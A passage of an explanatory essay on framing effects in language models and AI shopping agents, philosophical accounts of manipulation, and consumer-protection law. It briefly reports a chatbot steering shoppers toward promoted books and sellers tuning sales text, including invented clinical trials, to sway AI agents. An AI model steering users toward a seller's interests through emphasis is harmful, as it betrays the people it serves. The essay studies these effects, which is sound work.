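One rewording of the same fact had a larger effect than any sentence in the table. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair that "1 out of 10 buyers returns", even though it could see both descriptions. Claude Sonnet would pay 7.6% more, and Llama-3.3-70B would pay no more. Restating a percentage as a fraction, however, made no difference to GPT-4o.

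Comparing models this way is risky, because the price method measures a ratio:

worth of a sentence = its pull on the choice ÷ the model's sensitivity to price

When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose it 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro 44% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing the product described as having 10,000 customers when it cost more than twice as much as the other. The claim may have strongly influenced the model, or the model may just have given price very little weight. Conlon's formula leaves the same ambiguity when a researcher has only sales figures.

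### Gains, losses and stressed values

Rewording can also change models' choices about risk. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026), Chandramouli and Gernand gave models four problems built like the disease problem, each with a gain wording and a loss wording. Before choosing, a model could open up to four of seven cards with more details about the two options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model took the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

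| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With cards, the wording barely affected the choices of four of the models, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still showed gaps of 28 to 66 points between the gain and loss wordings. The cards may have reduced the models' sensitivity to wording less than this suggests. Most of the cards' details counted against the gamble, so they would push a model towards the safe option under the loss wording even if it remained just as sensitive to wording. Under the gain wording, the models already chose the safe option almost every time, so the cards could hardly increase that share. The version without cards also used a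 different prompt, which may explain some of the improvement.

None of these models reasoned at length before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to whether a choice involved gains or losses, while conversational models were more sensitive than people. By comparing related open models, the researchers traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

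But their two versions did not describe the same outcomes. In the gain version, the model chose between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure 3,500. In the loss version, it chose between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 3,500. Someone who cares only about the average result should gamble in the first case, since the gamble is worth 4,000 on average, and accept the sure loss in the second. Ge and colleagues counted this switch as consistent. Their result therefore shows that reasoning models do the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that they are unaffected by wording.

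No such calculation can settle what to advise about treatments, investments or careers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for a yes, a no or "uncertain" on 240 decisions of this kind, stating the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The answer changed in 32.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues had found insensitive, changed its answer about as often as the average.

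The models switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. Most often, they answered "uncertain" when they read about success and "no" when they read about failure. This difference could partly reflect an inference about the user, since someone who asks about a 40% chance of failure may sound more worried than someone who asks about a 60% chance of success. In a smaller test, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, so developers may be able to prevent much of the problem.

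*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested emphasis framing by rewriting moral dilemmas, court cases and other decisions to stress different considerations, always in favour of the option the model had rejected. It also tested ordinary paraphrases, because small models often change their answers for no good reason. These are the averages for three small open models.

| What the rewriting stressed | Decisions changed | Changed by an ordinary paraphrase |
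|---|---|---|
| Different values | 41% | 20% |
| Immediate or long-term results | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid detail | 13% | 15% |

Vivid detail had no more effect than a paraphrase. Stressing different values had the largest effect, but some of the rewrites changed more than emphasis. For example, one replaced a post's "harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader who knew only the second description would have good reason to judge the post differently.

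### How much the models resemble people

Cherep and colleagues also had 30 people choose between the same pairs of products as their agents. Adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" shifted people's choices by an average of 9.9 percentage points. It shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37.2 points and GPT-5's by 13.4, but the effect on nine of the 17 models was smaller than on people. When the two products had the same price and rating, the effect on GPT-4o reached 62.1 points, though there is no human figure for that version. The average includes "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which improves the deal and isn't just emphasis.

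Agents responded far more sharply to instructions about the user. They almost entirely ignored expert recommendations when told that she didn't trust experts, and followed them nearly every time when told that she valued such recommendations highly. Agents told of one preference also largely disregarded everything else, including price. A user can therefore protect herself from one kind of sales talk with a single sentence, but her agent may then neglect her other interests.

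These results show that some phrases that sway people also sway models, but the reasons may differ. A person may forget a fact or tire of comparing products, whereas the charger's wattage was in the text the model was processing when it chose. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the causes lie in what models learn during training, which draws on human writing, including accounts of famous framing experiments. After GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had read cards, almost all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, the scenario closest to the disease problem. Chandramouli and Gernand say that familiarity with the problem or the explicit mention of deaths could explain this, but they tested neither explanation.

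### When every seller writes for the agent

Even a small shop can test its sales pitches on a model thousands of times without any customers. Buecheler and colleagues tried nine sentences on GPT-4o, then retested the most effective one. Measured as a share of the price, its effect was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. If many people use the same model to shop, a sentence that works on it could influence all of their purchases.

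Competition can cancel the gain from emphasis. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine invented. When the descriptions were otherwise identical, the models always chose the well-known brand. Authoritative language in a rival's description, including invented clinical trials, had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in its rating or a 15.3% discount. Claims of scarcity and warnings about missing out had little effect. Because the invented trials are false information, the effect of authoritative language can't be attributed to emphasis alone.

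When one rival used such language, the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell to 19.8%. When all nine rivals did, it recovered to 93.8%. If the models had treated the trials only as evidence of quality, they should still have favored any of the nine over the well-known brand, which had no trial. The claim seems to have worked largely because it stood out, although nine similar trials might also have led the models to discount them. Rivals without the claim received no recommendations when others used it, so no rival could safely drop it.

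## When is directing attention manipulation?

Anyone who describes a product to a person or an AI agent has to mention some features before others, so directing attention can't be wrong in itself. Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberately choosing an emphasis isn't manipulative either, since a doctor has to give either a survival rate or a death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The philosopher Robert Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job off the train to make him late for the interview.

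Philosophers disagree about what makes emphasis manipulative, and their tests are easiest to compare by applying them to one case. Nadia is choosing between two cars at the same price. One is a shade of blue she loves, but it costs $600 a year more to run, or $3,000 over the five years she plans to keep it. The salesperson earns a bonus if he sells the blue car. He states both cars' running costs once, correctly and clearly, then talks about the paint for twenty minutes. Nadia buys the blue car.

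### Attention in the wrong place

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice, so on this account a salesperson can manipulate a customer whose beliefs are all true.

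Whether he has manipulated Nadia depends on what the colour is worth to her. If she would pay $1,000 extra for the blue, the running costs should count three times as much as the paint, and he has drawn her attention to the wrong thing. If she would pay $4,000 extra, the paint deserves more of her attention than the costs do. If her preferences are incomplete and she would pay somewhere between $2,000 and $4,000, her values don't determine which deserves more attention.

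Whether directing attention is manipulation also depends on the standard of relevance. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own view of what is relevant, so a salesperson who sincerely thinks colour is the most important thing about a car manipulates nobody by dwelling on it. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, which makes sincerity a much weaker defence.

Nagging is the hardest case for this account. Parents who give in to a teenager's demands for a new phone may have no false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or misplaced attention, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that such people make a different mistake, which is to act against their own better judgment. He redefines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. That definition doesn't cover parents who sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price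 of a phone. But nagging shows only that manipulation can occur without misplaced attention, so it doesn't excuse the salesperson.

A more relevant objection is that people often influence each other in non-rational ways that do no harm. Shlomo Cohen (2025) gives the example of calming someone's insecurities to make a social occasion easier, which he counts as manipulation. A host might do this by steering the conversation away from a guest's recent embarrassment. Cohen concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Others, such as Marcia Baron, presume that manipulation is wrong unless something makes it acceptable, as the rules of football do for a feint. The host could claim a similar exemption more easily than a salesperson with a bonus at stake.

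### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2016) defines manipulation as influence that doesn't "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. He objects to it because it fails to respect people's autonomy and because it may lead them to choose what benefits the manipulator, even though they usually know their own interests best. Only Nadia knows what the blue paint is worth to her. If the salesperson's talk replaces her judgment with his, he is deciding for her while knowing less than she does and standing to earn a bonus.

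But it isn't clear that he has stopped her from reflecting. She heard the figures, and she can ask about them or go home and think. His talk gives her little to deliberate about, but the test doesn't settle whether it engages her reflection "sufficiently", which is what the test was supposed to do. Other tactics fail the test more clearly. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein gives the example of burying key terms in fine print, which keeps people from making an informed choice.

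Graphic warnings are a strong counterexample. A film about texting while driving may tell viewers nothing new and work mainly by frightening them, but few people would call it manipulative. Conlon's reminders about cash values contained no argument either, and they helped people choose the better-paying option. Directing attention can give someone better material to reflect on, even if it doesn't appeal to her reflection directly.

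Sunstein can answer that such warnings leave people enough room to deliberate. He also accepts that some manipulation is justified, and he doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. That is reasonable for a lawmaker dealing with fine print, but it doesn't settle the salesperson's case.

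### Influence that people can't see

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They are particularly concerned with technology that finds and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, and one of their cases is advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers.

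A Facebook experiment that opens Sunstein's book *Manipulation* fits this definition well. For a week in 2012, the company changed the feeds of 689,003 users so that some saw fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Facebook wanted to know whether this would change the emotions users expressed, and it did, though only very slightly. The posts were real, but users had no way of knowing that Facebook had filtered their feeds for mood.

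Nadia, by contrast, can hear that the salesperson keeps talking about the paint, but she may not notice how this affects her. Hardly any of Conlon's participants mentioned his messages when explaining their choices, although the messages were in plain view. If an influence is hidden whenever people miss its effect, then an honest friend's emphasis is often hidden too. If it is hidden only when people can't detect the technique, then the salesperson's influence isn't hidden, and neither is that of a chatbot that labels the books it is promoting as "Sponsored", although such labels did little to protect shoppers.

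Guilt trips and peer pressure are difficult for this account because the target usually knows what is happening. Radim Belohrad responds that the manipulator hides his intentions, not necessarily his methods. That response covers a salesperson who poses as an impartial adviser, but not the nagging teenager, whose intention is obvious.

Whether a tactic exploits a weakness may matter more than whether it is hidden. Suppose the dealer's software predicts that Nadia buys on impulse when she is tired, so the salesperson offers her only evening appointments. Most people would find this worse than spending twenty minutes on the paint, and disclosing it in a notice on the wall wouldn't make it acceptable.

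*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three philosophers, argues that online manipulation harms people's autonomy more deeply than their finances. Sarah Buss disputes that manipulation undermines autonomy, because a manipulator usually relies on his target to make her own choice. Defenders can reply that autonomy also includes the ability to achieve one's own aims. If Nadia wants to save money and the salesperson's talk leads her to spend $3,000 more on fuel and repairs, she has made a choice but lost some control over whether it serves her.

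### Whether she would endorse the choice

Another approach is to judge an influence by its outcome. The salesperson manipulates Nadia if she wouldn't endorse buying the blue car after considering everything she knows. Robert Goodin's 1980 test for manipulation includes a similar condition, that the influence goes against what its target would presumably want. This approach is less demanding than Akerlof and Shiller's standard of what no one could possibly want, because only Nadia's own values count.

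But two customers can get identical treatment and differ in what they would endorse. If the salesperson gives the same talk to Nadia, who would pay $1,000 extra for the blue, and to Omar, who would pay $4,000, then he manipulates her but not him, even though he didn't know what either of them wanted.

The opposite problem arises when people welcome the result of manipulation. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She is later grateful, and most people would say the friend did the right thing. Even so, helping her without manipulation would have been better, so something about the method still seems wrong despite her gratitude. Defenders of the outcome test can deny that anything was wrong. A defender of autonomy can say instead that the friend briefly undermined the woman's autonomy to protect it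 in the long run, but then the wrong depends on more than the outcome.

Endorsement is also hard to measure, because the influence may still be affecting people when they are asked what they endorse. In the bookshop experiment, people whose chatbot had steered them kept their books about as often as everyone else. An outsider who judges what a person would endorse may also substitute his own values for hers. Sarah Skwire argues that Akerlof and Shiller do this in *Phishing for Phools*, calling some marketing manipulative because the resulting choices look irrational to them.

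Michael Klenk's account avoids some of these problems by considering how the influencer acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk thinks a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to do what the manipulator wants. The salesperson who never asks how far Nadia drives or what she can afford is careless, however much or little she values the colour. He treats Omar just as carelessly, so the verdict is the same for both.

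Klenk's account is also useful for websites and chatbots. Software that tests thousands of page designs and keeps whichever sells most may settle on one that misleads people, although nobody intended it. A definition based on carelessness rather than intent to mislead can cover this case, because the company chose a method that measures only sales. But the definition may be too broad, since a bored waiter reciting the specials also doesn't care whether he is giving anyone good reasons.

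### True beliefs in the wrong order

Noggle's test depends on the idea that a pattern of attention can be faulty even when every belief behind it is true. Traditional theories of knowledge provide standards for whether a belief is true and supported by evidence, but not for whether it should be the one that comes to mind. Nadia has good evidence for her belief that the blue car costs $600 a year more to run, so by those standards she has done nothing wrong.

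Sebastian Watzl argues in *The Ethics of Attention* (2022) that attention needs its own norms, as belief and action do. He thinks of attention as how a mind prioritizes the things it represents. On this view, two people can agree on every fact about a car but prioritize different ones, and we can ask whether one of them has her priorities wrong.

Jessie Munton applies a similar idea to prejudice in *Prejudice as the Misattribution of Salience*, arguing that it can consist entirely in how easily different pieces of information come to mind. For example, a man may know many accurate facts about an ethnic group, yet think of its crime rate first whenever he meets one of its members. Correcting his beliefs wouldn't help, because none of them is false. On Munton's view, he is prejudiced because his knowledge is unduly organised around the group.

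Ella Whiteley looks at the person who receives the attention. In *Harmful Salience Perspectives* (2022), she suggests that some women who have been raped may not want to testify because they don't want the rape to become the most salient thing about them, even though everyone who thought of them that way would believe something true. In a later article, she discusses people who object to being seen as "a woman first and a philosopher second". They complain that others pay too much attention to one of their real characteristics relative to the rest.

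These arguments make it plausible that true beliefs aren't enough, but they don't all apply to Nadia. Whiteley's cases involve harm to somebody else, but Nadia is attending to a car's paint, which has no interests to harm. If Nadia is at fault, it must be because her pattern of attention serves her own purposes badly.

A sceptic could say that this is imprudent but not a failure of knowledge, because attention can't be true or false. One reply is that attention can help or hinder someone answering a question. Someone deciding which car to buy needs to consider the facts that would change the answer, and $3,000 might. Conlon could measure such failures because everything in his experiment had a cash value. How much a car's colour should count depends only on what Nadia cares about, and she may not have worked that out.

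People can be at fault for paying attention carelessly, despite the objection that they can't help what catches their eye. They don't simply choose their beliefs either, yet others still criticise them for believing things carelessly. Nadia couldn't help noticing the paint, but she could have written down the running costs before she signed. Her carelessness wouldn't excuse the salesperson, just as leaving a bicycle unlocked doesn't excuse the person who steals it.

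### What the rules require

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Lawmakers have often taken a similar approach by giving buyers specific rights, such as the right to see the full price, though European law also contains some general bans on manipulation.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids or requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
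| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with consumers | Bans misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices | In force since the 2000s |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | Applies since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Those who supply or use AI systems | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
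| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Businesses dealing with consumers | Requires the advertised price to include unavoidable charges | These provisions apply since April 2025 |
| US Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees | Sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging | Requires a prominent total price | Applies since May 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Businesses dealing with consumers | Would ban deceptive or manipulative online interfaces and replace the 2005 directive | Proposed in November 2026 |

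### Misleading people with the truth

Under European law, true statements can count as misleading. A seller can breach Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive through the "overall presentation" of an offer, even if the information is factually correct. Article 7 covers sellers who hide important information or give it unclearly or at the wrong time. Both articles apply only if the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.

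Article 7 probably doesn't apply to Nadia's salesperson, because he told her the running costs clearly and before she decided. It might have applied if he had mumbled them while she was admiring the paint, or waited until she had signed. The directive regulates how well a seller conveys the important facts, and leaves him largely free to decide what to talk about afterwards.

The average consumer in this test is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which sets a legal standard for how much buyers should notice. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered how demanding that standard is in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority objected partly to how the bank had framed the offer. The court held that selling the two together is not unfair in all circumstances, but that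 cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. A regulator can therefore argue that a framing would mislead reasonably careful people, but it must still show that the framing did so in the circumstances.

### Platforms and AI systems

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act comes close to banning manipulative emphasis. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not require a false statement, and the article allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on particular practices, including giving some choices more prominence than others.

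But Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. That excludes most of what a platform does when it sells to consumers, and most cookie banners. The article also binds only platforms, so it wouldn't apply to a car dealer's own website.

The AI Act applies to more businesses but sets a much higher threshold for harm. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. According to the preamble, the harm doesn't have to be intended, which matters for systems that discover manipulative techniques by themselves.

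The European Commission's nonbinding guidelines of February 2025 include misdirection, which is drawing attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content, among the techniques covered by the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation. Truthful emphasis can therefore fall under the ban. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The Act's preamble also exempts common and legitimate advertising that complies with other laws.

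A chatbot that gave Nadia the same talk as her salesperson would probably be legal, because it would tell her the running costs and wouldn't keep her from noticing them. A chatbot that described rival books flatly, as in the bookshop experiment, would be closer to misdirection, but choosing a less suitable novel is hardly significant harm. The article also counts harm to a group, so a very large number of small losses might together qualify as significant.

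### Rules about prices

The UK and US rules on fees avoid most of these questions. Under the UK Act, an invitation to purchase must state the total price, including any fees, taxes or charges the buyer must pay. Leaving it out is unfair whether or not it would have changed anyone's decision, so a regulator doesn't have to find out whether a hotel guest never knew about a compulsory fee or knew and forgot.

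The US Federal Trade Commission's rule covers only two industries but goes further on emphasis. An advertisement that gives any price for a concert ticket or a hotel room must show the total price more prominently than almost any other pricing information. A seller who printed the total in small type below a large base price would break the rule even if every figure was correct. The rule comes as close as any of these laws to regulating attention weights directly. Sellers can still leave government charges and shipping out of the total, including some of the kinds of charges that shoppers overlooked in the supermarket and eBay experiments, though the rule doesn't cover the products in those experiments.

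Neither rule limits what a seller says about the product itself. A ticket website that shows the full price can still fill the page with pictures of the front row. The running costs of Nadia's car aren't part of its price, because she will pay them later and mostly to other people.

Another way to deal with one-sided emphasis is to require competing information. In the United States, new cars must carry a label showing their estimated annual fuel cost and how much more or less the buyer will spend on fuel over five years than with an average new car. The label stays on the window even if the salesperson talks only about the paint. The buyer can also learn what is typical from the comparison, rather than infer it from what the salesperson stresses.

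### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The existing rules on misleading actions and omissions would carry over, so the analysis of Nadia's showroom purchase would stay much the same. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) complain that the law's title hides the fact that it would cover offline as well as online sales.

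The change most relevant to emphasis is Article 10, which would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but covers ordinary online selling, where Article 25 left a gap. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

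An annex would ban certain designs in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, cites a count of ten such designs, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. These examples rely on falsehood, inertia or pressure, so a truthful page that dwells on a product's best feature could be prohibited only under the general ban. The Commission could add new designs to the annex without a new law, but only digital ones. Sibony and colleagues think the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist, so that it could also respond to new tactics in showrooms.

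The proposal is narrower on the exploitation of people's weaknesses, a central concern of Susser and colleagues. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on personalised advertising bans only profiling that targets minors or uses sensitive data such as health or religion. A dealer who learned from Nadia's browsing that she buys on impulse in the evening could advertise to her then without breaking that article, though the general rules on unfair practices might still apply.

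The European Parliament and the EU's member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Sibony and colleagues say it needs further scrutiny on whether it protects consumers well enough in relation to AI agents. If it passes in its current form, experiments like StubHub's could help show that a design changes what people buy, but not that the change amounts to manipulation. A dealer whose website truthfully emphasizes the blue paint would therefore have to wait for the courts to interpret "manipulation".
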